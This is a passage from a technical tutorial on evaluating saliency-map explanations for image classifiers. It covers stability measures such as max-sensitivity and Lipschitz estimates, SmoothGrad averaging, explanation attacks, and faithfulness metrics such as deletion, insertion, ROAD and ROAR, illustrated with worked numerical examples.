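| What changes | What stays fixed | What a different map may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The image, slightly | Model, pipeline, seed | The method or the model reacts to irrelevant detail |
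| The method's random seed | Model, image, settings | The method draws too few samples |
| A setting, such as the baseline image | Model, image | The two maps answer different questions |
| The training seed | Architecture, data, image | The two networks learned different cues |
| The weights, through fine-tuning | Image, pipeline | The network learned something new |

Each row needs its own test, because compressing an image and then recomputing its map with a new seed measures two effects at once.

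### Why gradients jump

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within one piece the same units are active and the gradient is constant. At the border between two pieces a unit switches on or off, and the gradient changes abruptly even though the output does not. The function $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ has just two pieces and shows the effect:

| | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (1.00, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.01 |
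| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |

The output changes by 0.01, but the gradient switches from one input to the other. The two gradients are $\sqrt{2}$ apart and the first has length 1, so the relative change is about 1.41.

Large networks behave the same way. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) changed a photograph in tiny steps, ending with a copy that no person could tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly.

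### Max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate

Two measures of stability look for the largest change in the map $M$ within a distance $r$ of the image $x$. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as

$$S(x, r) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \|M(x') - M(x)\|.$$

The local Lipschitz estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, introduced for explanations, divides the change in the map by the change in the image:

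$$L(x, r) = \max_{0<\|x'-x\|\le r} \frac{\|M(x') - M(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}.$$

Max-sensitivity is never larger than $r$ times the Lipschitz estimate, but the two can still differ greatly for the same map. At (1.00, 0.99) the border between the two pieces is 0.007 away, so the gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has a Lipschitz estimate of $1.41/0.007 = 200$. At (1.000, 0.999) the estimate is 2,000, and it grows without limit as the point approaches the border. Max-sensitivity remains 1.41 throughout. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity because it is finite whenever the scores are bounded.

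A stability score can depend heavily on the radius. At (1.00, 0.99), max-sensitivity is 0 for any radius below 0.007 and 1.41 for any larger one. The score therefore can't be interpreted without its radius. The radius should match the size of a disturbance the system will encounter in use, such as sensor noise.

The number of samples matters because a tester can try only some of the images in the neighbourhood, so the largest change found is a lower bound on the true maximum. Suppose that 1% of the neighbourhood produces a very different map. Ten random samples have about a 10% chance of including such an image, and 200 samples have an 87% chance, so the method looks more stable in the smaller test. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an optimiser instead of random samples and allowed it 200 evaluations for most methods, but only 40 for the slow methods LIME and SHAP. LIME still came out as the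 least stable on handwritten digits, even though having fewer evaluations would have made it look more stable.

Random noise is also a poor way to find the worst case in a large image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and a random step moves on average only about 1/400 of its length in any given direction. If the map is fragile in only a few directions, random samples will mostly miss them. A deliberate search gives a better estimate of the worst case than noise tests, which estimate how much the map changes under ordinary disturbances.

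Normalisation can change the result as much as the radius does. Max-sensitivity is defined without normalisation, so doubling every score in a map doubles the sensitivity. Dividing by the length of the original map removes this effect but exaggerates changes in maps whose scores are all tiny. For example, replacing each input of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with zero in turn gives the occlusion map (0.01, 0) at the first point and (0, 0.01) at the second. The absolute change is 0.014, which a user could ignore, but the relative change is again 1.41.

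Scaling each map by its highest score can make the wrong pixels appear to change. In an invented example, three pixels score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and then the first score doubles to 1.8. The scaled maps are (1.00, 0.67, 0.33) before and (1.00, 0.33, 0.17) after, so the first pixel looks constant and the other two appear to have halved. The Lipschitz estimate also depends on how the image is encoded. For maps on a fixed scale, it is 255 times smaller if pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola see no universally good value for the estimate and use it only to compare methods under the same conditions.

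### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad's average over $n$ noisy copies of the image is

$$\bar M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the average score of $x_1$ is the share of copies in which $x_1$ is the larger input. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and very many copies, this share is 0.53 at the first point and 0.47 at the second, and the relative change falls from 1.41 to about 0.11. The map is much more stable, but it now describes a neighbourhood of each point, so at (1.00, 0.99) $x_2$ receives almost half of the total score even though the output there depends only on $x_1$.

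More noise makes the map more stable and less specific. At (1.00, 0.50), where $x_1$ is clearly the larger input, SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives $x_2$ almost none of the score, but with $\sigma = 1$ it gives $x_2$ 36%. With still more noise the map approaches (½, ½) everywhere. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper bound on SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the map can change as the input changes. The bound is proportional to the largest gradient and inversely proportional to $\sigma$, so halving the noise doubles it. It does not depend on the size of the image.

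Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. Fifty copies may be enough for a clear picture but too few for a stability test. In the example, two SmoothGrad runs of 50 copies each at the same point, with different seeds, differ by about 0.16 on average in relative terms, which is more than the 0.11 that the change of input causes. To isolate the effect of the image, a tester can add the same noise patterns $\varepsilon_k$ to both images and measure the effect of the seed separately on an unaltered image. The seed's effect shrinks with the square root of $n$, so a hundred times as many copies would reduce the 0.16 to 0.016.

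The noise also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range. For example, a black pixel becomes darker than black in half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats these values as a source of noise in SmoothGrad's maps and puts their share at up to 12.6%.

On ImageNet, Yeh and colleagues found that averaging lowered the max-sensitivity of gradient maps from 1.16 to 0.59 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.93 to 0.48. For gradient maps on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the value was 1.15 with and without averaging, which contradicts their statement that averaging improved every method on every dataset.

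### Shifts and attacks that leave the output unchanged

The clearest tests of stability change the image in a way that provably leaves the model's output unchanged. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to every pixel of the MNIST digits and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. For a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$, a shift of $m$ requires a new bias of $b - w\cdot m$. Every activation from the first layer onward then stays the same, and so does the gradient.

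An invented network with one pixel, $f(x) = 2x + 1$, shows what happens to the maps. If the shift is −1, the second network is $2x + 3$:

| | Original, $x = 0.5$ | Shifted, $x = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1 | −1 |

Kindermans and colleagues saw the same pattern on the digits. Gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps stayed identical, while gradient times input and LRP maps changed. Whether Integrated Gradients maps changed depended on the baseline image. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged, so averaging does not fix this fault.

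A later experiment used a checkerboard instead of a constant as the shift, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps of Integrated Gradients with either baseline. These results are weaker evidence against the method than they seem. In the first experiment, zero means black before the shift and white afterwards, so the two maps compare the digit with different images. Integrated Gradients depends on the difference between image and baseline, so even a checkerboard cancels out if the tester adds it to both. In practice, a change in preprocessing can change what the baseline represents without anyone noticing, so a pipeline description should state the baseline in the units that the network receives.

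Other researchers searched for the small changes to an image that would change the map the most. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, was the first paper to show that minor changes to an image can alter its map substantially, according to Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. In an example from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, a ResNet trained on natural photographs gave the class "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for the original photograph and 0.7307 for an almost indistinguishable copy, but the two gradient maps were remarkably different. Dombrowski and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can choose what the new map will look like without changing the prediction. They attributed this to the curvature of the function the network computes.

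Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive its role for a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth activation function. The gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$, and so

$$\|M(x') - M(x)\| \le \sup_z |H''(z)| \; \|w\|^2 \; \|x' - x\|.$$

A small second derivative $H''$ and small weights keep the gradient map stable. The bound does not cover ReLU, which has no second derivative at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Softplus, a rounded version of ReLU with the formula $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, has a second derivative of at most $\beta/4$, so the bound applies to it. Smaller values of $\beta$ give a rounder corner and a more stable gradient. The derivation is a good explanation of the mechanism, but the bound is for one smooth layer and does not guarantee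 a stable map in a deep ReLU network.

### Compression, noise and attacks on medical images

Repetto and colleagues compared ordinary disturbances with deliberate attacks on three sets of medical images: skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. They used eight explanation methods for four convolutional networks and two others for four transformers.

Their attack looks for a copy $x'$ of the image that lowers the scores of the $k$ pixels with the highest scores in the original map. With $P$ for this set of pixels and $y$ for the original prediction, it minimises

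$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in P} M_i(x') + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}(x', y),$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalises a change of prediction. No pixel value may move by more than 2/255 of the full range, and the attack accepts only copies with the original prediction. The ordinary disturbances were reduced contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise, a grainy pattern. The results for a ResNet-50 on skin lesions, which classified 91% of the unaltered images correctly, include these:

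| Change to the image | Accuracy | SSIM, Grad-CAM++ | SSIM, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Attack, prediction unchanged | – | 0.53 | 0.62 |

Plain gradient maps of the same network fell to an SSIM of 0.29 under attack. Repetto and colleagues conclude that current methods are often unstable and that SmoothGrad is the most robust of the eight methods for convolutional networks.

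The attack results support the first conclusion well, because the prediction stayed the same. The compression and speckle results support it less, because accuracy fell by 14 and 18 percentage points, and a map should usually change when the network's prediction does. Reduced contrast is the fairest test of the three ordinary disturbances, since it hardly changed the accuracy of either the ResNet-50 or ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Its effect on the maps varied with the network. Grad-CAM++ maps kept an SSIM of 0.95 on the ResNet-50 but only 0.58 on ConvNeXt.

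Oddly, the SmoothGrad column shows almost the same similarity for a mild loss of contrast, a disturbance that lowered the network's accuracy by 18 points, and a deliberate attack. The other three convolutional networks show much the same pattern at different levels. One likely explanation is that SmoothGrad's random sampling causes most of the difference between maps. If so, these figures barely measure the effect of the image changes. Computing two SmoothGrad maps of one unaltered image with different seeds would show whether it does.

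The stability ranking also depended on the similarity measure. Under compression, SmoothGrad was more stable than Grad-CAM++ by Euclidean distance but less stable by SSIM. Scale may partly explain this difference. A smooth map that fills much of the image has a larger norm than a sparse one, so the same relative change produces a larger Euclidean distance.

Repetto and colleagues add a measure that tolerates small displacements. It averages each map over windows of 3 × 3 pixels, rescales the result to a sum of 1 and computes one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions. Gradient maps under attack on the ResNet-50 scored 0.75 on this measure despite their low SSIM. But two unrelated maps may also score high if both spread their scores over the whole image.

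### Retraining, fine-tuning and uncertainty bands

Two networks trained on the same data with different seeds may be equally accurate and still rely on different cues. If every boat in the training images is on water, one network may identify boats by the hull and the other by the water. Faithful maps of these two networks must differ, so low similarity after retraining doesn't prove that the explanation method is at fault. It does matter to a user who wants to draw conclusions about boats, or about a disease, from the map of one network. Repetto and colleagues report that Arun and colleagues examined this kind of repeatability on radiology images, both between networks of the same architecture and between different architectures.

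To tell the two explanations apart, a tester can cover the same image regions for both networks and compare how much the class score drops. If the drops are similar but the maps differ, the saliency method is at fault, whereas if the drops also differ, the maps may well be right.

The same comparison works for fine-tuning if the tester also fine-tunes the network twice, changing only the seed. The difference between the two runs' maps shows how much the map changes by chance, and only a larger change between the old network's map and the new ones suggests an effect of the new data. Such a change can be desirable, as when fine-tuning removed the irrelevant baboon from the maps that Yona and Greenfeld computed. The tester must also confirm that the target class still has the same position in the output, because fine-tuning often replaces the last layer.

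An uncertainty band summarises such repetitions. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, compute $T$ maps of the same image and record the mean and the spread of every pixel's score,

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} M_i^{(t)}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(M_i^{(t)} - \mu_i\big)^2}.$$

The maps can come from an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained with different seeds. They can also come from one network with dropout, which switches off a random part of the units in each pass. Suppose that five networks give one pixel scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and another pixel 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.0 and 0.7 (invented numbers). The first pixel has a mean of 0.80 and a spread of 0.06, while the second has a mean of 0.50 and a spread of 0.37. A user who saw only the average map would think the second pixel was moderately important,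 although none of the networks scored it between 0.1 and 0.7.

A band covers only the source of variation that produced it. For example, dropout passes through one network do not show what another training run would have learned. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye also display the ratio $\sigma_i/\mu_i$. This ratio needs care with signed scores because it becomes very large wherever positive and negative scores average to nearly zero.

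They adapt the two randomisation checks to bands. The spread should grow as random values replace more of the weights, and it should be larger for a network trained on shuffled labels. On house-price data, only ensembles passed both checks consistently. Dropout failed some combinations, and Flipout, a method that draws the weights from a learned distribution, often became more certain as its weights became random. On CIFAR-10 they tested only dropout, with Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, and report that both passed.

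The image result is weaker than the verdict suggests. The stated criterion was a larger spread, but the image experiments used SSIM to measure how much the pattern of the spread changed. After training on shuffled labels, the spread map of Integrated Gradients had barely changed, with an SSIM of 0.894 with the original. In the weight randomisation example, the spread map of Integrated Gradients faded until it was almost blank. A user would read that as certainty, even though the network had lost what it had learned. A tester should therefore check that $\sigma$ itself rises relative to the size of the scores.

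An ensemble band built from ten training runs can also be tested directly against the map from an eleventh. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about nine tenths of the new network's pixel scores should lie within two standard deviations of the mean of the first ten runs. If far fewer do, the band is too narrow.

### Training a network for stable maps

Bhusal and colleagues try to make the network itself easier to explain. They start from adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to increase its error, and add a block that blurs an early feature map, mixes its channels and adds the result to the original:

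$$A' = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times 1}(G_\sigma(A)).$$

Here $G_\sigma$ is a Gaussian blur. Under noise that left the prediction unchanged, gradient-based maps of adversarially trained networks had a higher SSIM than those of normally trained ones, and the blurring block raised it further. In a survey, 65 graduate students rated their trust in the classification from 1 to 5. The average was 2.02 for normal training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with the added block. The survey measured plausibility, and greater trust in a classification has drawbacks when the network has become less accurate.

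The second measure of stability, relative output stability, compares the change in the map with the change in the logits $z$, the network's scores before conversion to probabilities:

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\|\,(M(x) - M(x'))/M(x)\,\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x) - z(x')\|,\, \epsilon\big)}.$$

The maximum covers nearby images with the same predicted class, the division by $M(x)$ is pixel by pixel, and lower values are better. The results for ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, were:

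| Training | Accuracy | ROS, gradient | ROS, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.3% | 2.74 | 5.56 |
| Adversarial | 70.8% | 2.88 | 5.60 |
| Adversarial with Gaussian blur | 66.6% | 2.77 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training worsened this measure, and the blur partly reversed the damage. Normal training had the best value in all six comparisons of dataset and method in the main results. Mean and median filters did better than the Gaussian blur in some cases and beat normal training on ImageNette. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, a second table gives the Gaussian version a value of 4.16 instead of 4.36, which would beat normal training's 4.25.

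Some of the apparent harm may come from the measure itself. Adversarial training is meant to keep the output steady, which makes the denominator smaller. If the maps of two networks change by the same relative amount of 0.2 while their logits move by 0.5 and 0.1 (invented numbers), the ROS values are 0.4 and 2.0, and the network with the steadier output looks worse. Adversarial training also concentrated the maps' scores on fewer pixels, and dividing by the near-zero scores of the other pixels inflates the numerator. The gain in SSIM is therefore easier to interpret than the loss in ROS. Neither result justifies losing more than a quarter of the correct predictions on ImageNette for a better map.

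### Stability without a constant map

Yeh and colleagues point out that a procedure that returns the same map for every image has the best possible max-sensitivity, so the measure is only a partial standard. Their ImageNet results show the problem with ranking methods by stability alone. The most stable maps, with a max-sensitivity of 0.41, came from Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad averaging, although Guided Backpropagation maps hardly depend on the target class. The least stable, at 1.33, came from a method they had designed to predict the effect of removing square patches. It predicted this effect best, though it had an advantage in that test because it optimised the same quantity.

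A map should also change when the model's reasoning changes. The gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ flips when the other input becomes the larger one, and it is correct at each point. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that how stable a map should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a network needs to see the unstable influences too, while someone studying the subject of the images needs the influences that persist across nearby inputs.

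A saliency map can legitimately change when the model's output changes. To exclude the most obvious of these cases, the tester keeps only pairs of images with the same predicted class and nearly the same logit for it, within a tolerance chosen beforehand. The tester should compare logits because a probability near 100% can stay the same while the logits change considerably. The result should include the number of discarded pairs. These tend to be images near a decision boundary, where users may need an explanation most, and leaving them out can make the maps look more stable than they are.

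Reference values show what the remaining similarity means. In this invented example, all figures are average SSIM values, and each map uses a fresh seed:

| Comparison with the original map | Pipeline A | Constant map |
|---|---|---|
| Same image, new seed | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Faint noise, output unchanged | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated image | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Same image, last layers randomised | 0.25 | 1.00 |

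Pipeline A retains $(0.83 - 0.20)/(0.90 - 0.20) = 90\%$ of the similarity that its own randomness allows. It loses nearly all of that similarity when the last layers are randomized, so its stability does not come from being insensitive to those layers. The constant map has the best value in the second row, but the same calculation gives 0/0 for it, and it fails the dependence check in the last row.

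A network can compute the same score in different ways, so an unchanged output does not prove that the computation is unchanged. If the map changes between two images with the same score, the tester can take the region that lost importance, cover it in both images, and compare the effect on the class score. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, replacing $x_1$ with zero lowers the output by 0.01 at the first point and does not change it at the second. The change in the map was therefore correct, though it reflected a difference of only 1% of the output.

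## Measuring faithfulness and checking the metrics themselves

Covering one region of an image and rerunning the network tests one part of a saliency map. Faithfulness metrics repeat this over many regions and combine the results into one score. That score depends on which regions the tester covers, what covers them and how the results are combined, so the tester has to check the metric as well as the map.

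### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve shows how fast the class score falls as the highest-scored pixels disappear:

1. Compute the map and sort the pixels, or small patches, from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the first few per cent with a fill, such as black, grey or a blurred copy of the image.
3. Run the network and record the probability of the target class.
4. Replace the next few per cent as well, and continue until nothing of the image is left.
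5. Compute the area under the curve.

With probabilities $p_0, \dots, p_K$ after equal steps, the area is

$$A = \frac{1}{K}\Big(\frac{p_0 + p_K}{2} + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} p_k\Big).$$

Here is an invented curve with four steps:

| Share deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the map's order | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| In random order | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

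The first area is (0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10)/4 = 0.30. A smaller area is better because the probability falls sooner. An insertion curve starts from the fill and adds the highest-scored pixels first, so a larger area is better.

Region perturbation deletes whole patches and averages the drops instead of the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}(p_0 - p_k).$$

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and higher values are better. The two rows of the table give 0.56 and 0.40.

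### Faithfulness correlation and infidelity

Deletion uses only the order of the scores. Faithfulness correlation also uses their size. It draws random sets of pixels $S$, replaces each set in turn, and correlates the sum of the scores in the set with the drop in the output:

$$\mathrm{FC} = \mathrm{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S} M_i,\; f_c(x) - f_c(x_S)\Big),$$

where $x_S$ is the image with the pixels in $S$ replaced. The result lies between −1 and 1. A related metric, the faithfulness estimate, works through the pixels group by group instead of drawing random sets.

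Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced together with max-sensitivity, requires the scores to predict the actual size of the drop. If $I$ is the amount subtracted from each pixel, the metric is the mean squared error of the prediction,

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot M - (f_c(x) - f_c(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Lower is better. Because the scale of the scores matters, a map that a program has rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 no longer has a meaningful infidelity. The choice of $I$ matters just as much, as the function $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) shows. Occlusion gives the two inputs scores of 1 and 1, while Integrated Gradients gives them ½ and ½:

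| Removed | Actual drop | Predicted by (1, 1) | Predicted by (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Second input | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Both inputs | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the tester removes only one input at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and Integrated Gradients 0.25. If the tester also removes both together, the values are 0.33 and 0.17, and the ranking reverses. The best possible map for all three removals, (⅔, ⅔), still has an infidelity of 0.11 because no list of separate scores can describe this function exactly.

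### Two cues that can replace each other

Suppose a network gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.9 if the image shows a wheel or a handlebar, and 0.1 if it shows neither. When the image shows both, removing either one alone changes nothing. An occlusion map would therefore score both at zero, and a map that marks them would fail a test that removes one region at a time, even though removing both would lower the probability to 0.1.

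Deletion and insertion curves remove or add regions cumulatively, so they can show more. Divide the image into four equal regions, one with the wheel, one with the handlebar and two with background (all numbers are invented):

| Order of the regions in the map | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues first | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| One cue first, the other last | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Background first | 0.80 | 0.40 |

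Deletion gives the same score to the map that highlights one cue and the map that highlights neither, because the probability stays at 0.9 until both cues are removed. Insertion can't separate the map that highlights both cues from the map that highlights one, since one cue is enough to bring the probability to 0.9. Together the two metrics distinguish all three maps, so it's a good idea to report both.

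### When the mask itself lowers the score

A photograph with blacked-out regions is unlike the images in the training data. Its class score may fall because the deletion removed evidence, or because the network responds unpredictably to blacked-out regions. Deleting random pixels is a valid control only if the deleted regions have a similar shape. Isolated pixels scattered over the whole image disturb its texture everywhere, while one compact region leaves the rest intact. This may partly explain why random deletion beat both maps in the AgroVisNet test. A fairer control for a compact map deletes equally compact regions in random places.

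The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map traces the outline of a bird and the tester fills the marked area with grey, the image contains a grey patch shaped like a bird. Remove and Debias (ROAD), a variant of deletion, is meant to hide the outline by filling each missing pixel with the average of its neighbours plus a little noise. For example, if two missing pixels lie in a row between pixels with the values 10 and 40, their values before the noise are 20 and 30, because each must be the average of the values on either side of it. For a whole image, the program solves such equations for all missing pixels at once.

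Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, applied several metrics to eight explanation methods for ImageNet classifiers. These are some of their results for a ResNet-50:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | ROAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.059 | 0.500 | 0.292 |
| LRP | 0.071 | 0.603 | 0.199 |
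| SmoothGrad | 0.101 | 0.387 | 0.447 |
| RISE | 0.134 | 0.642 | 0.170 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.169 | 0.616 | 0.201 |

Integrated Gradients was the best of the eight methods on deletion but the second worst on ROAD. When the methods are ranked from best to worst on each metric by their average scores, the rank correlation is −0.62 between deletion and insertion, −0.33 between deletion and ROAD, and 0.90 between insertion and ROAD.

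The shape of the maps may explain this. Integrated Gradients gives its highest scores to scattered pixels. Replacing them with a constant value leaves holes all over the image, which may confuse the network whatever the pixels contained. Interpolation fills isolated holes almost perfectly, so it restores most of the evidence. The faithfulness scores of such maps are therefore probably too high with a constant fill and too low with interpolation.

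Other fills have drawbacks too. A blur avoids sharp edges but leaves the colours and rough shapes, which may be enough for the network to recognise the class. Interpolation fills a large hole with a smooth patch that is also unlike a photograph. A generative model can paint a realistic background, but it may paint the object back in or add evidence for another class, so the tester has to check a second network.

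### Retraining and fine-tuning

Remove and retrain (ROAR), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2019, deals with unfamiliar images by training new networks on them:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image with the original network.
2. Replace the highest-scored share of each image, for example 30%, with a constant colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, with several seeds.
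4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat for other shares, and repeat everything with randomly chosen pixels as a control.

If the maps found the important pixels, the new networks should be much less accurate than the control networks. Hooker and colleagues reported that many popular methods did no better than random selection. Only VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients of noisy copies of the image, and SmoothGrad-Squared, which uses the squares of those gradients, did better.

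ROAR takes a lot of computation. Testing five methods at five shares of removed pixels with three seeds requires 75 training runs, not counting the control. The result also describes the new networks, not the one that produced the maps. In the bicycle example, suppose that the original network used only the wheel. A correct map marks the wheel, but after the wheel is removed, the new network learns to use the handlebar and is just as accurate, so the correct map fails the test. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of metrics for explanations, warns that redundant features can hide the effect of a removal and that retraining changes the model in uncontrolled ways. Retraining also makes it easier for a network to use the shape of the holes as a clue. If the maps always mark two round wheels, the new network can learn that two grey discs mean "bicycle".

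Testers can save computation by fine-tuning the original network on images with random holes, then using this one network both to compute the maps and to test them. The network has then been trained on images with missing regions, and one training run is enough to test every saliency method. However, fine-tuning makes the network less dependent on any particular region, so it may use more cues than before. The results apply to the fine-tuned network, so if the deployed system uses the original, the tester must either show that the two networks respond similarly to removals or deploy the fine-tuned one.

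### Testing the metric with dummy maps

One way to test a metric is to score maps known to contain no information about the model. Three such dummy maps are easy to make: random scores, the output of an edge detector and a bright blob in the centre. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues added these to nine real methods and scored all twelve with 14 metrics. They used 2,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50.

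As expected, random maps did well in the randomisation tests and the constant blob had the best possible max-sensitivity. More surprisingly, the local Lipschitz estimate ranked the edge detector among the best methods, though its output depends on small details of the image.

The faithfulness metrics gave the most confusing results. With a ResNet-50, deleting single pixels and deleting patches both ranked the random map highly. Monotonicity, which checks whether the class probability rises as more important pixels are added, ranked the blob best on one dataset and worst on the other. No faithfulness metric ranked all three dummies low for every network and dataset.

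Stassin and colleagues expected a reliable metric to give dummy saliency maps poor scores, but this is too strict for two of them, the central blob and the edge detector. Photographs often show the object in the centre, so deleting a central blob can remove the evidence early, and an edge detector also marks much of the object. These maps may deserve a moderate score even though they explain nothing about the model. It is more useful to require that a real method beat them. A metric that ranks random scores highly is harder to defend.

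The choice of fill changed some rankings greatly. Stassin and colleagues repeated the tests with black, white and two kinds of random values, and compared the rankings by Kendall's $\tau$. Without ties, $\tau$ is the share of pairs of methods that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For 12 methods there are 66 pairs, so a $\tau$ above 0.9 means that at most three are reversed. Patch deletion kept a $\tau$ above 0.85 between any two fills, while for single-pixel deletion and monotonicity it sometimes fell below 0.2. Patch deletion is therefore better if the ranking should not depend on the fill. But it was also one of the metrics that ranked random maps highly, so a stable ranking can still be wrong.

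The shape of a map can dominate other metrics too. Average drop multiplies the image by the map, which darkens low-scored pixels, and measures how much of the class probability is lost. In Vandersmissen and Oramas's study, the average loss on the ResNet-50 was 15% for Grad-CAM and 97% for Integrated Gradients. A map with only a few bright pixels blackens nearly the whole photograph, even if those pixels are the right ones. Stassin and colleagues recommend using faithfulness metrics to compare methods whose maps have a similar structure, such as two gradient-based methods.

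### Do different images and metrics give the same ranking?

A metric's average can favour one method even if the ranking changes from image to image. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested for this with a method from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests, where the true value is also unknown. They treated the ranking of saliency methods on each image as one rater's judgement and checked whether the rankings agreed. They found that metrics can be statistically unreliable and inconsistent, so rankings based on them may be untrustworthy.

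The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. If the rankings disagree 30% as much as random ones would, $\alpha$ is 0.70. A value near 0 means that the average ranking says little about the next image.

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) applied this check to metrics for a version of the grid test in which two of the four photographs show the target class. Its precision metric is the share of the positive scores that falls on those two photographs. With a ResNet-50, the method that scored best was highly consistent across images when the classes were cats and sports cars ($\alpha$ = 0.88) and fairly consistent on ImageNet as a whole (0.71). With a VGG-11, $\alpha$ stayed below 0.6. The metric is therefore reliable enough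 to choose a method for the ResNet-50 but less reliable for the VGG-11.

Fresz and colleagues also tested whether the same images are difficult for every saliency method. The correlations between methods were mostly below 0.8. They came close to 1 for some pairs of methods on two breeds of mountain dog that the networks could hardly tell apart, which suggests that the methods failed together. Fresz and colleagues call this comparison "inter-method reliability", but Vandersmissen and Oramas use the term for agreement between two metrics.

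Reliability does not make a metric valid. A metric that counted bright pixels might rank the methods identically on every image, giving an $\alpha$ of 1, without measuring faithfulness. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map would get a perfect score from their own metrics if its only scored pixel were in the correct photograph.

Stassin and colleagues compared metrics with each other and found two pairs that were nearly redundant. Sparseness and complexity, which both measure how concentrated a map is, had a $\tau$ of 0.94 to 1.0, and max-sensitivity and its average version had a $\tau$ of 0.88 to 1.0. No pair of faithfulness metrics was significantly correlated on all networks and datasets, although these metrics are all supposed to measure the same property.

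Klein, Lüth and colleagues found conflicts on a much larger scale with LATEC, a benchmark they published in 2024. They evaluated 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics across several architectures and types of input, 7,560 combinations in all. They warn that conflicting metrics carry a high risk of unreliable rankings. If a paper reports two or three metrics, its conclusion may depend on which ones were chosen. The benchmark can show how often metrics disagree, but not which of them is right.

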